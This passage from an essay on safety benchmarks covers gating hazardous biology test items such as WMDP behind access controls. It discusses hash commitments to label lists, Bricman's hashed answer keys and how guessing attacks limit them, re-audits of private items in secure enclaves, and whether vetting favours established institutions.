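The framework covers biological AI tools, so applying it to benchmarks is an inference. The labels for WMDP's biology questions would be at level 1, since they are already public. Labels for a test with a private answer key might be at level 2 or 3, because a leak would reveal part of the key. A test built from real laboratory protocols would be at level 4, as would any list of its sound items.

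The equivalent of a hosted service would be a website that accepts a model's answers and returns its score on the robust subset. More people could use it, but repeated scores would gradually leak the labels, as on Kaggle. Carter and Butchello recommend monitoring the number and pattern of each user's requests and checking heavy users further.

Even light vetting takes staff time and money. One case study in the report describes an unnamed small organisation in much the same position as IBBIS, with data and software from a study of DNA screening. It had already spent staff time on its access scheme, and it expected to spend more on each applicant and to pay legal fees for user agreements and export-control questions. A university group that maintains a benchmark may not have the staff to vet applicants for years.

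An easier option is to publish most of a test and require a simple attestation for access to the rest. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a project built over a hackathon weekend, did this with 75 prompts for testing how models refuse biological requests. DeLeeuw published the 53 less hazardous prompts and put the other 22 behind an attestation on Hugging Face. Readers can judge the style and quality of the set from the public prompts, but the attestation doesn't stop anyone willing to lie.

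### Committing to a list now and opening it later

The team can use a hash function to prove to readers without access that it has not altered its labels since a certain date. The function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files give the same hash. Unlike an encrypted file, a hash has no key that turns it back into the original.

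The team combines its label list with a salt, which is a long random string, and publishes the hash of the two together:

commitment = hash(salt, label list)

The team keeps the list and the salt private. Later, perhaps when the maintainer retires the test, it publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare the result with the hash in the original report.

Without the salt, outsiders could recover a short list by guessing. Suppose a private test has 33 questions and the team has announced that 11 are exploitable. The number of possible lists is:

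33! / (11! × 22!) = 193,536,720

If there were only a few possible lists, a laptop could hash all of them in minutes and see which one matched the published hash. Trying every possible list isn't feasible for a test with 1,273 questions, but an unsalted hash would still let someone confirm that a leaked or reconstructed list was genuine. A secret random salt of 128 bits prevents both, because an outsider would have to guess the salt as well.

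A commitment doesn't show that the labels are right. It also leaves a dishonest team some room to cheat:

- The team could publish hashes of several different lists in different places and later open only the most convenient one. Readers should therefore accept only a hash printed in the report itself.
- The hash shows that the list existed by a certain date, but the team may have seen the models' scores before then. If the maintainer holds the models' answers, it can refuse to calculate corrected scores until the team has published its hash.
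- The team might never open the list. It should name a date or an event, such as the test's retirement, and give a copy of the list and salt to someone else. This also guards against honest accidents, since a lost salt or a reformatted file would make the commitment impossible to verify.

The committed file should include the prompts, the exact model versions and the rule for flagging items. Otherwise, the team could reveal a genuine list but misdescribe how it made it.

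A test may stay in use for many years, which is a long time to wait for proof. The team can allow earlier spot checks by committing to each label separately, with a different secret salt for each one. (Without salts, anyone could uncover a label in two guesses, "exploitable" and "sound".) A reviewer then picks items at random, and the team opens only those. If one label in ten were wrong, a random sample of 30 would include at least one wrong label about 96% of the time:

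1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

The reviewer must choose the items after the team has committed, and must see the questions and answers to judge whether the labels are right. If the team reveals the sample publicly, the maintainer may have to retire those 30 items, which would leave a test of 1,273 questions largely intact but a test of 33 with only three.

### Publishing an answer key that nobody can read

Hashing can also let people score a model without seeing the correct answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes this for tests on subjects such as bioterrorism, where a readable answer key could itself be a hazard. His procedure goes as follows:

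1. Several experts write questions with short, exact answers. They hash each answer together with its question, which serves as the salt.
2. They send the questions and hashed answers to an auditor, who never sees a readable answer.
3. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers in the same way.
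4. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any question on which the hashes disagree.
5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, alongside the hashed answers.
6. Anyone can now put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

The salt here is public, so it serves a different purpose from the secret salt in a commitment. Because each question has its own salt, an attacker has to hash a list of likely answers again for every question, rather than hashing it once and comparing the results with the whole test.

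Attackers can still guess, so Bricman makes each guess expensive by using a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, one hash takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor. The protection then depends on how many answers are plausible:

| Type of answer | Plausible answers | Time to check one reply | Time to try every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
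| Multiple choice | 4 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| A name from a specialist list | 10,000 | 1 minute | 7 days |
| A name from a very large catalogue | 1,000,000 | 1 minute | 1.9 years |

The scheme therefore fails for a multiple-choice test like WMDP. Hashing one model's answers to the 1,273 biology questions would take an honest evaluator about 21 hours on one core, and an attacker could hash all four options for every question in about 85 hours. Slowing the hash down wouldn't help, because the attacker would still need only four times as long as the evaluator.

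Free-text questions are much better protected, but an attacker with a thousand cores could still try a million answers to one question in about 17 hours. If a language model ranks the candidates and the right answer is among its first 100, the attacker needs less than two hours on a single core. Bricman acknowledges this weakness and aims only to make guessing take too much computation to be attractive.

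Exact matching also limits which questions can be used. A correct answer with a different spelling produces a different hash and scores zero, so the questions need answers that experts would all write the same way, such as a standard chemical name. That rules out most questions about planning or judgement. Outsiders also can't inspect the key for errors. If every model fails a question, they can't tell whether the question is hard or the key is wrong, and the experts' agreement in step 4 is the only safeguard. However, free-text questions have no answer options, so they can't contain the kind of cue that affects WMDP.

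The questions remain public and could draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong, or 10% by getting only those right.

A hashed answer key also doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score. Bricman hopes developers will eventually be able to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that a particular model, given the right questions, earned the score its developer reported. In 2023, he described the necessary tools as being at an early stage.

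### Running the audit again on private items

A second team can test the claim by repeating the audit on the private items and publishing only totals. WMDP's 122 held-out biology questions would be a good start. A choice-only score near 50%, as on the public set, would suggest the held-out questions contain the same shortcuts, while a score near 25% would suggest they don't. The sampling margin on 122 questions is about nine points either way, small enough to tell those results apart. Publishing an exact total would reveal at most 7 of the 244 bits in the answer key.

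When a second team checks a list of labels, matching totals aren't enough, because two teams can flag the same number of items but choose different ones. Take a 500-question test on which each team flags 120 items. Even if both teams had chosen at random, they would have about 29 flagged items in common and would give the same label to 64% of all items. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

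κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Random choices give a kappa of about zero. If the teams had 90 flagged items in common, they would agree on 88% of items, and kappa would be about 0.67. They could publish the overlap and the kappa without naming any items, though someone with access to both lists would need to calculate them.

What the second audit proves depends on how closely it follows the first. If the second team uses the same models and prompts, it can detect invented results and programming errors, but it will repeat any weakness in the method. For example, if a choice-only test flagged sound items in the first audit, it will flag them again. A team that uses different models can find out whether the labels depend on which models were used. A subject expert has to read a sample of the flagged items to find out whether they are faulty.

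The second team also needs a way to work on the items without taking them away. Archives of sensitive personal data use secure enclaves, computer systems where researchers can analyse records but can't freely copy them out. O'Neil and Deacy's *Getting & Managing Data Access* describes the rules at N3C, which holds the health records of millions of patients. Each researcher must apply separately for each project, and results must go through a formal review before leaving the enclave. SOMAR, a social-media data archive at the University of Michigan, has a similar system for its most sensitive datasets. Applicants must submit a CV, documents from an ethics review and a restricted-use agreement.

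A choice-only audit would fit well inside an enclave, because the models used in *Deep Ignorance* are free to download and can run there without sending questions to an outside company. Auditing a proprietary model is harder, because either the questions have to go to the developer's servers or the developer has to place its model in the enclave, which many developers would refuse to do.

Reviewers must check the results for more than copied questions, because two totals that look harmless can reveal a label when compared. If a team reports 120 exploitable items in the whole test and 119 in the same test without item 17, then item 17 is exploitable. The team and the owner should agree on a short list of totals before the audit starts, and no total should cover only a few items. The owner should be able to block a result only if it reveals private material.

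### Does vetting protect insiders?

Critics can object that controlled access lets established institutions check one another's work while keeping everyone else out. Carter and Butchello find good grounds for this concern, reporting that tests of legitimacy often favour people at wealthy, well-known institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees said some scientists may be afraid to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts. A platform run by the US government might also deter people in other countries.

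A benchmark's owner has another reason to be selective about reviewers, because their findings might embarrass the owner. The owner could approve only friendly reviewers, take months to answer the others, or use a confidentiality agreement, like those in some jailbreak bounties, to suppress an unwelcome finding.

Even the DNA-screening scheme isn't fully independent of the people whose work it protects. Microsoft funds it, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer is an author of the study. Carter and Butchello list another author, Tessa Alexanian, as working for IBBIS, which handles the requests. None of this shows that the committee has treated anyone unfairly, and people who understand a specialised hazard will often know one another. But Microsoft doesn't say whether an approved user who finds a mistake in the study may publish it. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*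 (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same subject, isn't an independent check, because its 13 authors include all 12 from the original study.

Better rules would answer part of the objection. Carter and Butchello want hosts to publish their criteria and apply them consistently, and they count peer review and reproducing a result as legitimate reasons for access. An applicant without a well-known employer could offer a reasonable explanation instead, and one interviewee wanted a person to judge these cases rather than an automated check. A benchmark's owner could go further by letting an outside body decide who gets access and publishing how many applications are refused. The agreement should cover the items and labels but let reviewers publish their conclusions without the owner's approval.

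These rules won't help someone who lacks the resources to apply or doesn't want to give their name. Commitments are more useful to that person, because anyone can check the list without permission once it is opened, though that may take years. The owner can also reduce the problem by asking applicants for less. Grant documents and a colleague's reference are reasonable conditions for access to real laboratory protocols, but they are excessive for a list of exploitable questions, where a leak would at worst force the maintainer to replace some items.
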